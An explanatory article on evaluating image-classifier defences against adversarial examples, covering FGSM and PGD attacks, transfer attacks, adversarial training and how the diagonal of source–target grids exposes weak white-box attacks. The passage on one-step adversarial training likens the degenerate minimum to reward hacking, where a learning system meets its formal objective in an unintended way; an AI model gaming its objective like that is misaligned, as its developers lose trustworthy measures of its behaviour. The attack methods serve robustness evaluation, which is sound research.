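# Comparing adversarial defences with transfer attacks: grids of source and target models and what the diagonal shows

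## Adversarial examples, attacks that transfer, and defences

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the standard case, a classifier labels a photograph correctly, an attacker shifts the pixel values by amounts a person would hardly notice, and the classifier then gives a different label, often with high confidence. Researchers have proposed many defences, but a model's ordinary test score doesn't help in choosing between them because it only covers unaltered images. One common way to compare defences is to compute attacks on several models and test each set of attacked images on all of them, which gives a grid of scores. The meaning of those scores depends on how much the attacker may change an image, how the attack finds the change, and what the attacker knows about the model.

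### The perturbation budget

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give the usual definition in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. A changed input x′ is an adversarial example for the original x if the distance between the two is at most some small number ε and the model misclassifies x′. (Papers differ on whether the model must have classified x correctly.) The number ε is the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on the distance measure. For images, the most common choice is the maximum norm, ℓ∞, which is the largest change to any single pixel value.

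An 8-bit image stores each brightness value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. With a budget of ε = 8/255, about 0.031, an attacker can change a value of 120 to anything between 112 and 128, or between 0.439 and 0.502 on the rescaled range. A value of 3 can rise to 11 but fall only to 0, because the result must still be a valid image. The attacker can change every value in the image at once, each by up to 8. Each image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes that much of this research uses, has 3,072 such values (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each).

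RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, allows each pixel value to change by up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on the larger photographs of ImageNet (Bunzel, 2026, *VanillaBench*). It also has a CIFAR-10 track that measures Euclidean distance (ℓ2) with a budget of 0.5. This budget is considerably tighter, since changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 produces a Euclidean distance of about 1.74. Scores under different budgets or norms are therefore not comparable, even on the same dataset.

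Real attackers need not keep their changes to an input within a norm bound. Carlini and colleagues call threat models that assume such a bound "highly limited", but defend them because they are precise enough to work with and because a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

### How a gradient attack works

Random noise of this size does little harm, because its effects on the output mostly cancel. An attacker has to pick the direction of the change, and can do so using gradients, as developers do when training neural networks. The loss, L, is a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the correct label. During training, the developer computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to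 the input, and adjusts the pixels to increase the loss.

The simplest version is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label and θ the model's weights. The gradient ∇ₓL holds one number per pixel value, positive where a higher value would raise the loss and negative where a lower one would. The sign function reduces each of these numbers to +1 or −1. Multiplying the signs by ε and adding the result to x moves every pixel value by the full budget in the direction that would raise the loss. A clipping step then keeps the values between 0 and 1.

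Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the success of such small perturbations to many tiny changes adding up. A linear model multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and sums the products. If every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum moves by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. For a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255, the sum moves by about 96m, although no single input moves by more than 0.031. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen. One FGSM step with a budget of 0.25 made an undefended network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

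FGSM uses the gradient at x for the whole distance, and the loss of a real network can bend along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₖ, y)) )

In this formula, xₖ is the image after k steps and α is the step size, normally well below ε. The projection Π moves any pixel value outside the allowed range to the nearest edge of that range. With steps of 2, the pixel value of 120 might go to 122, 124, 126 and 128, and a further step to 130 would be projected back to 128. If the gradient changes sign, the value moves back the other way. Attackers often start from a random point inside the budget and repeat the run from several such points. *Auto-ART* (2026), a testing framework, defaults to 100 steps of 2/255.

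The extra steps make the attack stronger. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested one defended CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 8 out of 255. It classified 87.3% of the untouched test images correctly, 56.1% after FGSM, 50.0% after seven PGD steps and 45.8% after twenty. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The conjecture rests on experiments on particular networks, and they allow that isolated points with higher loss could exist that such a search would miss.

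### Robust accuracy

What one would like to know about a target model t is its robust accuracy, the share of test images that it classifies correctly under every change within the budget:

R*(t) = E [ min 1{ t(x′) = y } ], with the minimum taken over all x′ such that ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

The expression 1{ t(x′) = y } equals 1 when the model gives the right label and 0 when it does not. The minimum is the score on the worst allowed version of the image, so it is 0 if any allowed change makes the model give a wrong label. The expectation E averages this minimum over test images and their labels. Carlini and colleagues write the same quantity with a loss in place of the 1-or-0 score.

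The average over images is easy to estimate from a few thousand of them, but the worst case for each image is hard to find. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 whole-number settings, which makes roughly 10 to the power 3,780 allowed versions of one picture. That is too many to try, and the loss is too irregular a function of the pixels for a formula to give its maximum. Researchers therefore run an attack, such as PGD, and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. PGD can miss a change that would fool the model, so the resulting figure can overstate the model's robustness.

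Formal verification can prove that an image is safe from attack. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that the technique scales badly, needs a lot of computation and handles only some of the operations that networks use. For most of the models that people compare, the only evidence of robustness comes from attack results.

### What the attacker knows

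Both formulas above need the weights θ. An attacker who has them can mount a white-box attack. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, define the white-box attacker as having the architecture, the training procedure, the training data, the random numbers used in training, and the final weights. This attacker also knows the defence. Carlini and colleagues insist on that last point, which they borrow from Kerckhoffs' principle in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works.

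A transfer attack needs no access to the target. The attacker takes or trains another model for the same task, computes adversarial examples on it with white-box methods, and applies them unchanged to the target. The model that supplies the gradients is the source model (many papers call it the surrogate or substitute), and the model under attack is the target model, or victim. Tramèr and colleagues assume this attacker knows the target's architecture and training procedure, but not its weights or the randomness used in training them. In their experiments the attacker is slightly stronger, because the source models share the target's training data.

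In a query attack, the attacker cannot look inside the target model but can send it inputs and use its outputs. If the target returns confidence scores, the attacker can make small changes to the input and estimate the gradient from how the scores change. If it returns only a label, the attacker can search along the boundary where the label changes. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

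Some attacks combine queries with transfer. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) sent 800 queries to classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, trained a simple substitute model on the outputs, and computed adversarial examples on the substitute. Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19% of these examples and Google's misclassified 88.94%. This attack queries the target to build the source model, whereas a pure transfer attack doesn't use the target until the test.

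### Why adversarial examples transfer

The first study of adversarial examples in deep networks, by Christian Szegedy and colleagues in 2013, already reported transfer. It coined the term and found that the same altered image often fools networks with other architectures, or networks trained on other parts of the data. Battista Biggio and colleagues independently found a similar gradient-based method that year, as NIST records. In 2016 Papernot and colleagues measured the extent of transfer. They trained five kinds of classifier on MNIST, with five models of each kind trained on separate portions of the data, and tested every model on examples computed against the others of its kind. More than 94% of the examples transferred between logistic regression models, and at least 49% between neural networks. Examples also transferred between different kinds of model, but the rates varied widely.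 Decision trees misclassified between 47% and 89% of the examples they were tested on, depending on the source model, and the neural network between 1% and 38%.

Explanations of why attacks transfer are partial. On Goodfellow and colleagues' linear account, models that learn the same task learn similar weights, so an input change that lines up with one model's gradient pushes the others the same way. NIST cites later work suggesting that models share parts of their decision boundaries, and that transfer success depends on how inherently vulnerable the target is and how complex the source is.

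An attack that fools its source model more often can transfer less well to other models. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, computed attacks on a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, with a budget of 16/255. One-step FGSM fooled the ResNet-50 on 49.2% of images and VGG-16, an older design, on 54.6%. The ten-step version fooled the ResNet-50 on 99.6% but VGG-16 on only 36.5%. A common interpretation is that repeated steps overfit the source by exploiting quirks that other models do not have. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, adopt this view when they explain why attackers randomly resize or shift the image between steps. Adding momentum, so that each step carries over part of the previous direction, raised the VGG-16 figure to 57.9% without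 reducing the ResNet-50 figure.

### Adversarial training and other defences

The most studied defence is adversarial training, which means training the model on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues write it as one problem nested inside another:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part is the attack, which searches the set S of allowed changes for the change δ that makes the loss as large as possible. The outer part is ordinary training, which adjusts the weights θ to make that worst loss small on average. In practice, for each batch of training images, the developer runs PGD against the current weights and then updates the weights on the altered images. With seven PGD steps, each update takes about eight gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training.

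What a model learns from adversarial training depends on the quality of the attack used to generate the training examples. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on a mixture of clean and FGSM images and cut their MNIST network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that with larger perturbation budgets, a network trained on FGSM examples overfits to them and has no resistance to PGD, so they trained on PGD examples instead. Adversarial training also reduced their CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on clean images from 95.2% to 87.3%.

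Results have since improved slowly. Bunzel's survey of RobustBench covers 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models from 2018 to 2024, scored at 8/255 with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The models average 53.44% accuracy under attack, and the best reaches 75.28%, with 93.6% on clean images.

Other defences leave the training examples as they are. Input processing transforms or "purifies" the image before classification to try to remove the attacker's change. Randomisation makes the prediction partly random. Its best-known form, randomized smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of the image and returns the most common label. For some images, it can prove that no change below a certain Euclidean size will alter the result. A third group changes the training loss or the labels used in it. In defensive distillation, for example, a network learns from another network's output probabilities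 instead of hard labels.

NIST describes a history of defences that looked good against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones. Several had only made the gradient useless to the attacker, so PGD stopped finding adversarial examples that still existed. Researchers call this failure gradient masking.

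## How a source–target grid is built and why its diagonal is white-box

A source–target grid is a table of test results with one row for each source model and one column for each target model. Papernot and colleagues used this format in 2016 for results on transfer between kinds of classifier, and Yanpei Liu and colleagues used it in 2017 for large networks trained on ImageNet. Papers differ in which models they put on the diagonal and in what they count in each cell, so two grids that look alike can contain quite different numbers.

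### Filling in the cells

The procedure for n models has four steps:

1. Choose the n models, a set of N labelled test images, a perturbation budget and an attack, such as PGD with a set number of steps.
2. Run the attack on each model in turn. This produces n sets of altered images, one for each source.
3. Have every model classify every set, including the set that came from the model itself.
4. Enter the share of correct answers in the cell for that source and target.

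If x′ᵢ(s) is the altered version of image i that the attack produced on source s, and yᵢ is the correct label, the cell is

A[s,t] = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1{ t(x′ᵢ(s)) = yᵢ }

Each row shows how different models classify the same altered images, and each column shows how one model classifies altered images from different sources. A[s,t] and A[t,s] usually differ because both the images and the classifier have changed. Many evaluators add a row for each model's clean accuracy, measured on the unaltered images.

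A full grid of n models takes n attack runs and n² evaluations. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) built grids of twelve ImageNet networks for *BlackboxBench*, a benchmark of black-box attacks, so each attack method needed 12 runs and filled 144 cells. Most of the computing goes into the attacks. With a 100-step attack, twelve sources need 1,200 gradient computations per test image, while filling all 144 cells needs only 144 classifications per image. Adding a source therefore takes much more computing than adding a target, because it requires another full attack run.

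Many grids are not square. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) had 36 network architectures, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version, so a full grid would have had 72 × 72 = 5,184 cells. They judged that this would take too much computation and be too hard to interpret, so they chose eight sources and sixteen targets, which makes 128 cells of 2,000 images each. Wang and colleagues compute most of their examples on a single ResNet-50 and test them on a dozen other models and defences, so their grid is mostly a single row. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) tests models that answer questions about pictures. Its grid has only two rows, Gemma and LLaVA, because only those models allowed gradients to run back to the raw pixels.

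### Why the attack is white-box when source and target coincide

In row s, the attacker follows the gradient ∇ₓL(θₛ, x, y), computed with the source model's weights θₛ. On the diagonal, s and t are the same trained model, so this is the gradient of the network that will classify the result. Elsewhere in the row, the attacker uses the source's gradient because they do not have the target's.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. Write gₛ and gₜ for the gradients of the two models' losses at the same image, with one entry for each pixel value j. A small FGSM step of size ε, computed on the source, changes the target's loss by approximately

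ΔLₜ ≈ ε · Σⱼ gₜ,ⱼ · sign(gₛ,ⱼ)

When s = t, each term is the absolute value of gₜ,ⱼ, so to this approximation the sum is the largest that any change within the budget can produce. When the models differ, every pixel value at which their gradients have opposite signs subtracts from the total. If the signs matched only by chance, the terms would mostly cancel, as they do for random noise. A transfer attack works to the extent that the signs agree at the pixel values where the target's gradient is largest.

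The difference can be large. The vision-language paper measures damage as a fall in AUROC, a score for how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. An altered image lowered its source model's AUROC by 0.444 to 0.760. Across 18 transfers to other models, the largest fall was 0.051.

The calculation covers only one small step. Over a whole budget the loss can curve and the attack can stall, so a diagonal cell is sometimes higher than another cell in its column, which suggests a problem with the attack. A diagonal cell can also overstate the target's robust accuracy R*(t), since a better attack could lower it. Mądry and colleagues measured three accuracies on their defended CIFAR-10 network, under FGSM and under seven and twenty PGD steps. All three are white-box results for the same weights and budget, so any of them could go on the diagonal.

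### The attack has to include the whole defence

Many defences add something to a classifier, such as a filter in front of it or random noise inside it. If an evaluator computes gradients on the bare classifier and then tests the resulting adversarial examples on the complete system, the source and the target are different models. That cell of the grid is a transfer result, even if its row and column have the same name.

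Meng and Chen's defence, MagNet, uses autoencoders, which are networks trained to reproduce their input. Some act as detectors and reject an image if it differs too much from their reconstruction. Another reconstructs each image that passes, and the classifier sees only this reconstruction. Ge, Chau and colleagues (2020) point out in *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* that the original evaluation considered only adversarial examples made without knowledge of MagNet. Since every part is a neural network, an attacker can join the parts into one large network and compute gradients through all of it. A later attack defeated MagNet by including a term for evading the detectors in the attack's objective function.

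If a defence adds fresh noise each time it classifies an image, the gradient from a single pass reflects only one draw of the noise, and the attack may fail on the next draw. The usual remedy, expectation over transformation, averages the gradient over many draws so that each step raises the average loss. When the vision-language paper tested randomized smoothing, images transferred from an attack that ignored the smoothing did not reveal the weakness, but an attack aimed at the smoothed model exceeded the paper's safety threshold in every case tested. The same paper tested five input purifiers only with attacks that ignored them, and it labels those results a lower bound.

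Even harmless preprocessing can distort a grid by changing the units of the attack budget. Awad and colleagues found that some standard image networks rescale pixel values inside the model, while others leave this to a separate function. MobileNet's function maps the range from 0 to 255 onto the range from −1 to 1. A change of 1 in the rescaled image is therefore half the full range, or about 128 brightness levels, while a change of 1 in the original image is a single level. Setting ε = 1 for both kinds of network gives one attacker more than a hundred times the budget of the other. Awad and colleagues avoided this by building the rescaling into every model that lacked it.

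### Same weights, same recipe or same family

People use the word "diagonal" for cells of three kinds, and only one of them is white-box throughout.

The diagonal is white-box in the strict sense when the source and target are the same trained model, with identical weights. This is the case if the grid's rows and columns stand for individual trained models.

Often they stand for defences instead. An evaluator may train a defence twice, with the same architecture, data and settings but a different random seed, which changes the initial weights and the order of the training images. One copy then serves as the source and the other as the target. The cell where the defence meets itself is a transfer attack between siblings. Ge and colleagues call this setting translucent-box: the attacker knows the architecture, the defence, the training algorithm and the distribution of the training data, but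 not the weights that came out of training. (Many other papers call it black-box. They object that an attacker who knows this much is hardly facing a black box.)

Ge and colleagues describe the standard procedure for this case. The evaluator trains m models with one defence, computes N examples on each, and tests every model on the (m − 1)N examples computed on the other models. This gives a success rate over m(m − 1)N trials. Ge and colleagues trained 16 models for each defence, which makes 240 pairs of source and target. The procedure skips the 16 white-box cells, where the source and target are the same model.

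A defence may do better in these trials than under white-box attack. Ge and colleagues argue that the extra resistance must then come from randomness in training, which makes the siblings differ, and that a determined attacker can overcome much of it. Their attacker optimises each example against eight siblings at once and keeps it only if it also fools at least five of seven others. These examples transfer much better but require larger changes to the image. On CIFAR-10, the changes needed to fool one undefended network had an average Euclidean size of 0.17, compared with 0.25 for fooling eight together. The result for siblings can therefore vary greatly for the same defence, depending on how hard the attacker tries.

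The remaining kind of diagonal comes from averaging over groups of models. Zheng and colleagues took three sizes of network from each of four families, then reduced their 12 × 12 grid to a 4 × 4 grid of family averages. Each diagonal cell of the smaller grid averages nine cells of the original, of which three are white-box and six are transfers between networks of different sizes in the same family. If the white-box attacks always succeeded and the transfers succeeded 60% of the time, the average would be 73%, which is neither the white-box rate nor the transfer rate.

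A family average may also contain no white-box pairs. Awad and colleagues condense their 128 cells into a 2 × 2 table of adversarially trained and standard models. Average accuracy is 13.16% when adversarially trained sources attack adversarially trained targets, and 32.88% when both are standard. Each figure averages 32 pairs, formed from four small source networks and eight different, larger target networks, so no network attacks itself. The 13.16% is therefore transfer accuracy, not white-box accuracy. It was measured at a budget of 16/255, for networks whose adversarial training used a budget of only 2/255.

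Some papers exclude white-box cells from the grid or from the comparison of results. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) uses 18 models as sources and drops all of them from the targets, which leaves 78 targets for CIFAR-10 and 85 for ImageNet. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025) marks the white-box results with an asterisk and ignores them when picking the best black-box result for each target. Both choices make sense for ranking transfer attacks, since an attack nearly always succeeds on its own undefended source. They are less suitable for judging a defence, because they exclude the cells in which the attacker knew the most about the defence.

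### Orientation and units

There is no fixed convention for whether a grid's sources go in the rows or the columns. Zheng and colleagues put the sources down the side and the targets along the top. Awad and colleagues do the same in their 2 × 2 table, but their heatmap of individual pairs has the sources along the bottom and the targets up the side. Swapping rows and columns leaves the diagonal of a square grid unchanged, so a reader who has the orientation wrong may misread every transfer result without noticing.

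Some papers report the target's accuracy under attack, which falls as the attack gets stronger, and others report an attack success rate, which rises. The success rate has several definitions, and not all of them allow it to be converted to accuracy. In the table below, A is accuracy under attack and C is the same model's clean accuracy.

| Measure | Images in the count | Relation to accuracy |
|---|---|---|
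| Error rate | All | 1 − A |
| Untargeted success rate | All | 1 − A |
| Untargeted success rate | Those the target first classified correctly | About 1 − A/C |
| Fooling rate, given that the source was fooled | Those that fooled the source | Needs the results for each image |
| Targeted success rate | All | Shows only that A is at most 1 minus this rate |

The network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3% and an accuracy of 45.8% after twenty PGD steps. The attack's success rate was therefore 54.2% over all images, but 1 − 0.458/0.873, or 47.5%, over the images that the network first classified correctly. The second calculation assumes that the attack never turns a wrong answer into a right one, which is usually close to the truth.

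Papers can also define the fooling rate differently. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) defines it as the share of all adversarial examples that fool the target. Gu and colleagues define it as Q/P, where P is the number of examples that fool the source and Q is the number of those that also fool the target. Under their definition, every diagonal cell is 100% by construction, even if the attack fooled the source on only a few images, so the diagonal gives no information about the source's robustness.

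Their rate also cannot be calculated from ordinary success rates. In the results of Wang and colleagues, one-step FGSM fooled the source, a ResNet-50, on 49.2% of images and VGG-16 on 54.6%. Anywhere from 3.8% to 49.2% of the images could have fooled both networks, so Gu and colleagues' fooling rate could be anything from about 8% to 100%.

In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the model to output one particular wrong label, and any other mistake counts as a failure. The success rate can therefore be low even when the model makes many errors.

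### One row of the BlackboxBench leaderboard

The public BlackboxBench leaderboard has results for nine CIFAR-10 networks. Each table covers one source network, with attack methods in rows and target networks in columns, so a source–target grid for a single attack combines rows from several tables. The grid below is for I-FGSM, which repeats FGSM in small steps. It shows success rates in per cent for the four source networks and five of the nine targets.

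| Source | VGG19-bn | Inception-V3 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | WRN-28-10, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19-bn | **98.5** | 36.7 | 49.2 | 49.8 | 4.3 |
| Inception-V3 | 9.8 | **100** | 28.3 | 15.1 | 4.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 14.2 | 21.6 | **100** | 23.4 | 4.2 |
| DenseNet-121 | 9.4 | 8.8 | 19.5 | **100** | 4.1 |

The row labels are a safe inference, because a different network has a success rate at or near 100% in each of the four tables, and Zheng and colleagues used four source models on CIFAR-10. In the bold cells, the source and target very probably share the same weights, not just the same architecture, because Zheng and colleagues list a single set of trained CIFAR-10 models for their transfer experiments, with no separate copies for sources and targets. In the code for *BlackboxBench*, a benchmark maintained by the SCLBD lab, a sample settings file for ImageNet lists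 the same saved ResNet-50 as the source and as the first target.

The leaderboard gives the VGG19-bn row a mean success rate of 0.429 over all nine targets. That mean includes the 0.985 success rate against VGG19-bn itself. The mean over the other eight networks is 0.360, which is the better estimate of how well the attack transfers.

The 4.3% for the adversarially trained network is almost certainly the share of images that received the attacker's chosen label, which means the attacks in these tables are targeted. The network classifies only 89.69% of unaltered images correctly, so an untargeted attack should score at least the clean error rate of 10.3%. For the same reason, the 4.3% does not imply an accuracy of 95.7%. In other leaderboard tables, which appear to cover untargeted attacks, I-FGSM examples from VGG19-bn succeed about 32.5% of the time against the same network.

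The adversarially trained network has a column in this grid but no row. Nobody computed an attack on it, so the grid has no white-box result for its only defended model. The four figures in that column, all between 4.1% and 4.3%, are for attacks computed on undefended models.

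## What a cell proves, and how the diagonal tests the attack

Every cell in a target's column is an upper bound on that target's robust accuracy R*(t). The bound holds no matter which model supplied the adversarial examples or how strong the attack was. Comparing the cells of one column can also show that the white-box attack on the diagonal missed some adversarial examples.

### Why each cell is an upper bound

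Take one test image xᵢ with the correct label yᵢ. Let rᵢ(t) be target t's score, 1 or 0, on the worst allowed version of the image. The altered image x′ᵢ(s), which the attacker computed on source s, is one of the allowed versions. Therefore

rᵢ(t) ≤ 1{ t(x′ᵢ(s)) = yᵢ }

If t misclassifies x′ᵢ(s), the right-hand side is 0, so rᵢ(t) is 0 too, and no later result can change that. If t classifies x′ᵢ(s) correctly, rᵢ(t) could still be 0, because a better attack might find another version that fools t. Averaging over all N test images gives

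R*(t) ≤ A[s,t] for every source s

where R*(t) is the robust accuracy on those N images. Neither the source's weights nor the attack's formula appears in the argument. PGD on the target, a transfer attack and random noise all give valid bounds, provided that the altered images stay within the budget.

The lowest cell in a column gives the tightest upper bound of any cell in that column, though counting image by image can give a tighter one. No cell gives a lower bound, so the cells alone cannot rank two defences. If defence P scores 60% and defence Q scores 50%, P's robust accuracy lies between 0% and 60% and Q's between 0% and 50%, so P may well be the weaker defence.

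### The diagonal check

A perfect white-box attack would find an allowed change that fools t whenever one exists. The diagonal cell would then equal the robust accuracy, and the bound above would give

A[t,t] = R*(t) ≤ A[s,t]

The diagonal should therefore be the lowest cell in its column, or tied for lowest. If another cell is lower, the white-box attack missed some adversarial examples, and the gap between the two cells is the minimum it missed. Suppose a target classifies 700 of 1,000 images correctly under white-box attack but only 620 under a transfer attack. Then for at least 80 images, the transfer attack found adversarial examples that the white-box attack did not.

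The check can reveal a weak attack, but passing it doesn't show that the attack is strong, because a diagonal cell can be the lowest in its column and still lie far above R*(t). Several defences have passed the check and later failed. The comparison is also valid only within a column, since the cells along a row belong to different targets with different robust accuracies.

### Premises and innocent explanations

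The argument depends on four conditions:

- Both cells use the same test images.
- Both attacks have the same budget in the same norm.
- Both cells count the same thing, so that a targeted white-box attack does not compete with an untargeted transfer attack.
- The white-box attack covers the complete defence.

When both cells use the same images and the target is deterministic, a single image that the target classifies correctly under the white-box attack but misclassifies under the transfer attack proves that the white-box attack missed an adversarial example. Sampling error matters if the two cells use different random samples. With 1,000 images per cell and accuracies near 50%, each cell has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, and the difference between them has a standard error of about 2.2. A gap of up to about 4.4 points, or two standard errors, could be due to chance.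 A chance gap is more likely in a column with many sources, because the evaluator is comparing the diagonal with the lowest of many noisy accuracies.

When a defence is randomised, chance still affects the results even if the images are the same. *Keep It Real*, a 2025 paper on purification defences, reports that a diffusion-based purifier sometimes misclassifies images that it otherwise gets right. If a defence classifies an image correctly 95% of the time whatever the attacker does, it has a 64% chance of making at least one mistake in 20 trials. An evaluator who tries 20 transfer attacks and one white-box attack could mistake such a chance error for evidence of a flaw in the white-box attack. Repeating each test with fresh random draws, the same number of times for every attack, removes the problem.

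A real violation shows that the attack on the diagonal was inadequate, but the reason may be trivial, such as a programming error or too few steps. It also does not show whether the defence does some good.

### A grid of five ImageNet models

Tramèr and colleagues published a grid in which two of the five models fail the check. Three of the models are ordinary ImageNet classifiers: Inception v4, Inception v3 and Inception ResNet v2. The other two are adversarially trained versions of Inception v3 and Inception ResNet v2. Their training examples came from Step-LL, a one-step attack similar to FGSM. Where FGSM moves the image away from the correct class, Step-LL moves it towards the class that the model considers least likely, y_LL:

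x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y_LL))

Alexey Kurakin and colleagues had trained the defended Inception v3 and found that it withstood one-step attacks but not multi-step ones. Multi-step examples did not transfer reliably between models, so they concluded that the model should resist transfer attacks too.

Tramèr and colleagues tested this by running Step-LL on each of the five models, with ε = 16/256 and 10,000 random test images. Any wrong answer counts as an error, even if it is not the least likely class. They reported error rates with the targets in rows. The table below converts these to accuracies in per cent and puts the sources in rows. "Adv." marks the adversarially trained models.

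| Source | Inception v4 | Inception v3 | Inception v3 adv. | Inception ResNet v2 | Inception ResNet v2 adv. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | **39.8** | 56.2 | 63.7 | 62.0 | 69.0 |
| Inception v3 | 60.8 | **30.4** | 64.4 | 62.0 | 69.7 |
| Inception v3 adv. | 68.9 | 63.6 | **73.4** | 69.2 | 74.3 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 63.4 | 57.9 | 64.8 | **49.3** | 69.4 |
| Inception ResNet v2 adv. | 69.1 | 64.9 | 64.1 | 68.1 | **78.6** |

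Each undefended model's accuracy is lowest on the diagonal, by 13 to 26 points. For both defended models, the diagonal cell shows the highest accuracy in its column. The defended Inception v3 classifies 78.0% of unaltered images correctly. An attacker with its weights reduces that to 73.4%, while an attacker with only Inception v4 reduces it to 63.7%.

Sampling error cannot explain the 9.7-point gap. Even if the two cells were measured on separate samples of 10,000 images, the gap would be about fifteen standard errors. If they were measured on the same 10,000 images, the white-box attack failed to find adversarial examples that exist for at least 970 of them.

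The measured benefit of the defence depends heavily on which cells are compared. On the diagonal, adversarial training raises the accuracy of Inception v3 from 30.4% to 73.4%, a gain of 43 points. Under the strongest transfer attack on each version, it raises accuracy from 56.2% to 63.7%, a gain of 7.5 points. The defended model's robust accuracy is at most the 63.7% in the Inception v4 cell, so the 73.4% on the diagonal overstates it.

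### How training can spoil the attack

When a developer uses a one-step attack for adversarial training, the attack's output stands in for the worst allowed change, and the training problem becomes

min over θ of E [ L(θ, x′(θ), y) ]

Here x′(θ) is the one-step example computed on the current weights. The weights θ appear twice because they determine both how the model classifies the attacked image and which attacked image it receives, so training can reduce this loss in two different ways.

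One is to make the model robust, so that no allowed change raises the loss much. The other is to change the gradients so that the one-step attack picks a harmless change while harmful ones remain within the budget:

L(θ, x′(θ), y) ≪ max over allowed x′ of L(θ, x′, y)

Tramèr and colleagues call the second solution a degenerate global minimum. They compare it to reward hacking, in which a learning system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designer did not intend.

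Suppose that raising one pixel's value by 16 levels would increase the loss a lot, but that the loss dips slightly over the first level or two. The gradient at the original image is then negative, so FGSM lowers the pixel by 16 levels. The loss hardly changes, even though raising the pixel by the same amount would still increase it a lot.

Measurements on the ImageNet models fit this account. On 1,000 test images, Tramèr and colleagues found that the one-step attack Step-LL reached 19% of the loss of an iterative attack on the ordinary Inception v3, and 7% on the defended one. The cosine similarity between the one-step and multi-step changes, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.13 for the ordinary model and 0.02 for the defended one. The defended model's gradients had not vanished, since they were larger on average than the ordinary model's (0.17 against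 0.10), but they pointed the attacker in the wrong direction.

The rows of the defended models provide more evidence. Examples from the ordinary Inception v3 reduce Inception v4's accuracy to 60.8%, but examples from the defended Inception v3 reduce it only to 68.9%. For Inception ResNet v2 the figures are 62.0% and 69.2%. If adversarial training had only made the model better at classifying Step-LL examples, the examples computed on it should have stayed about as harmful to other models. Instead, even undefended models classify them more accurately. A weak row alone would not be conclusive, since a source can transfer badly for other reasons, but here it is consistent with the column.

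### A random first step

If the misleading slope exists only close to the original image, an attacker can avoid it by moving away before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues tested this with an attack they call R+Step-LL, which first moves every pixel value up or down at random by 8/256, half the budget. It then computes the gradient at that point and uses the other half for a Step-LL step. The total change stays within 16/256, and the attack still needs only one gradient computation.

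The next table gives white-box accuracies in per cent for this attack, for plain Step-LL and for two successive Step-LL steps. The last column repeats the lowest transfer result from the grid.

| Target | Step-LL | Random step, then Step-LL | Two Step-LL steps | Lowest transfer cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | 39.8 | 29.5 | 21.5 | 60.8 |
| Inception v3 | 30.4 | 20.0 | 13.7 | 56.2 |
| Inception v3 adv. | 73.4 | 35.2 | 41.7 | 63.7 |
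| Inception ResNet v2 | 49.3 | 43.7 | 30.1 | 62.0 |
| Inception ResNet v2 adv. | 78.6 | 62.5 | 58.4 | 69.0 |

The random step raises the white-box error of the defended Inception v3 from 26.6% to 64.8%. The model's accuracy is now 35.2%, well below every transfer cell in its column, as it should be. The defended Inception ResNet v2 also passes this check. Against the defended Inception v3, using the first half of the budget for a random step even works better than using it for a gradient step.

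The random step makes examples transfer less well, so an evaluator might use it on the diagonal and plain Step-LL elsewhere. The check still works, because the upper bound holds for any attack within the budget.

The same pattern appears on MNIST, where Tramèr and colleagues adversarially trained five small networks with FGSM at a budget of 0.3. Four of the five were more accurate under white-box FGSM than under the strongest transfer attack. One classified 96.3% of the white-box examples correctly, but only 70.7% of those from another architecture. Adding a random first step to the white-box attack reduced its accuracy to 82.9%, which is still above 70.7%, so the modified attack was also missing adversarial examples.

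The fifth network passed. It randomly drops some input pixels during training, which probably makes the training examples more varied. Removing that feature brought the problem back.

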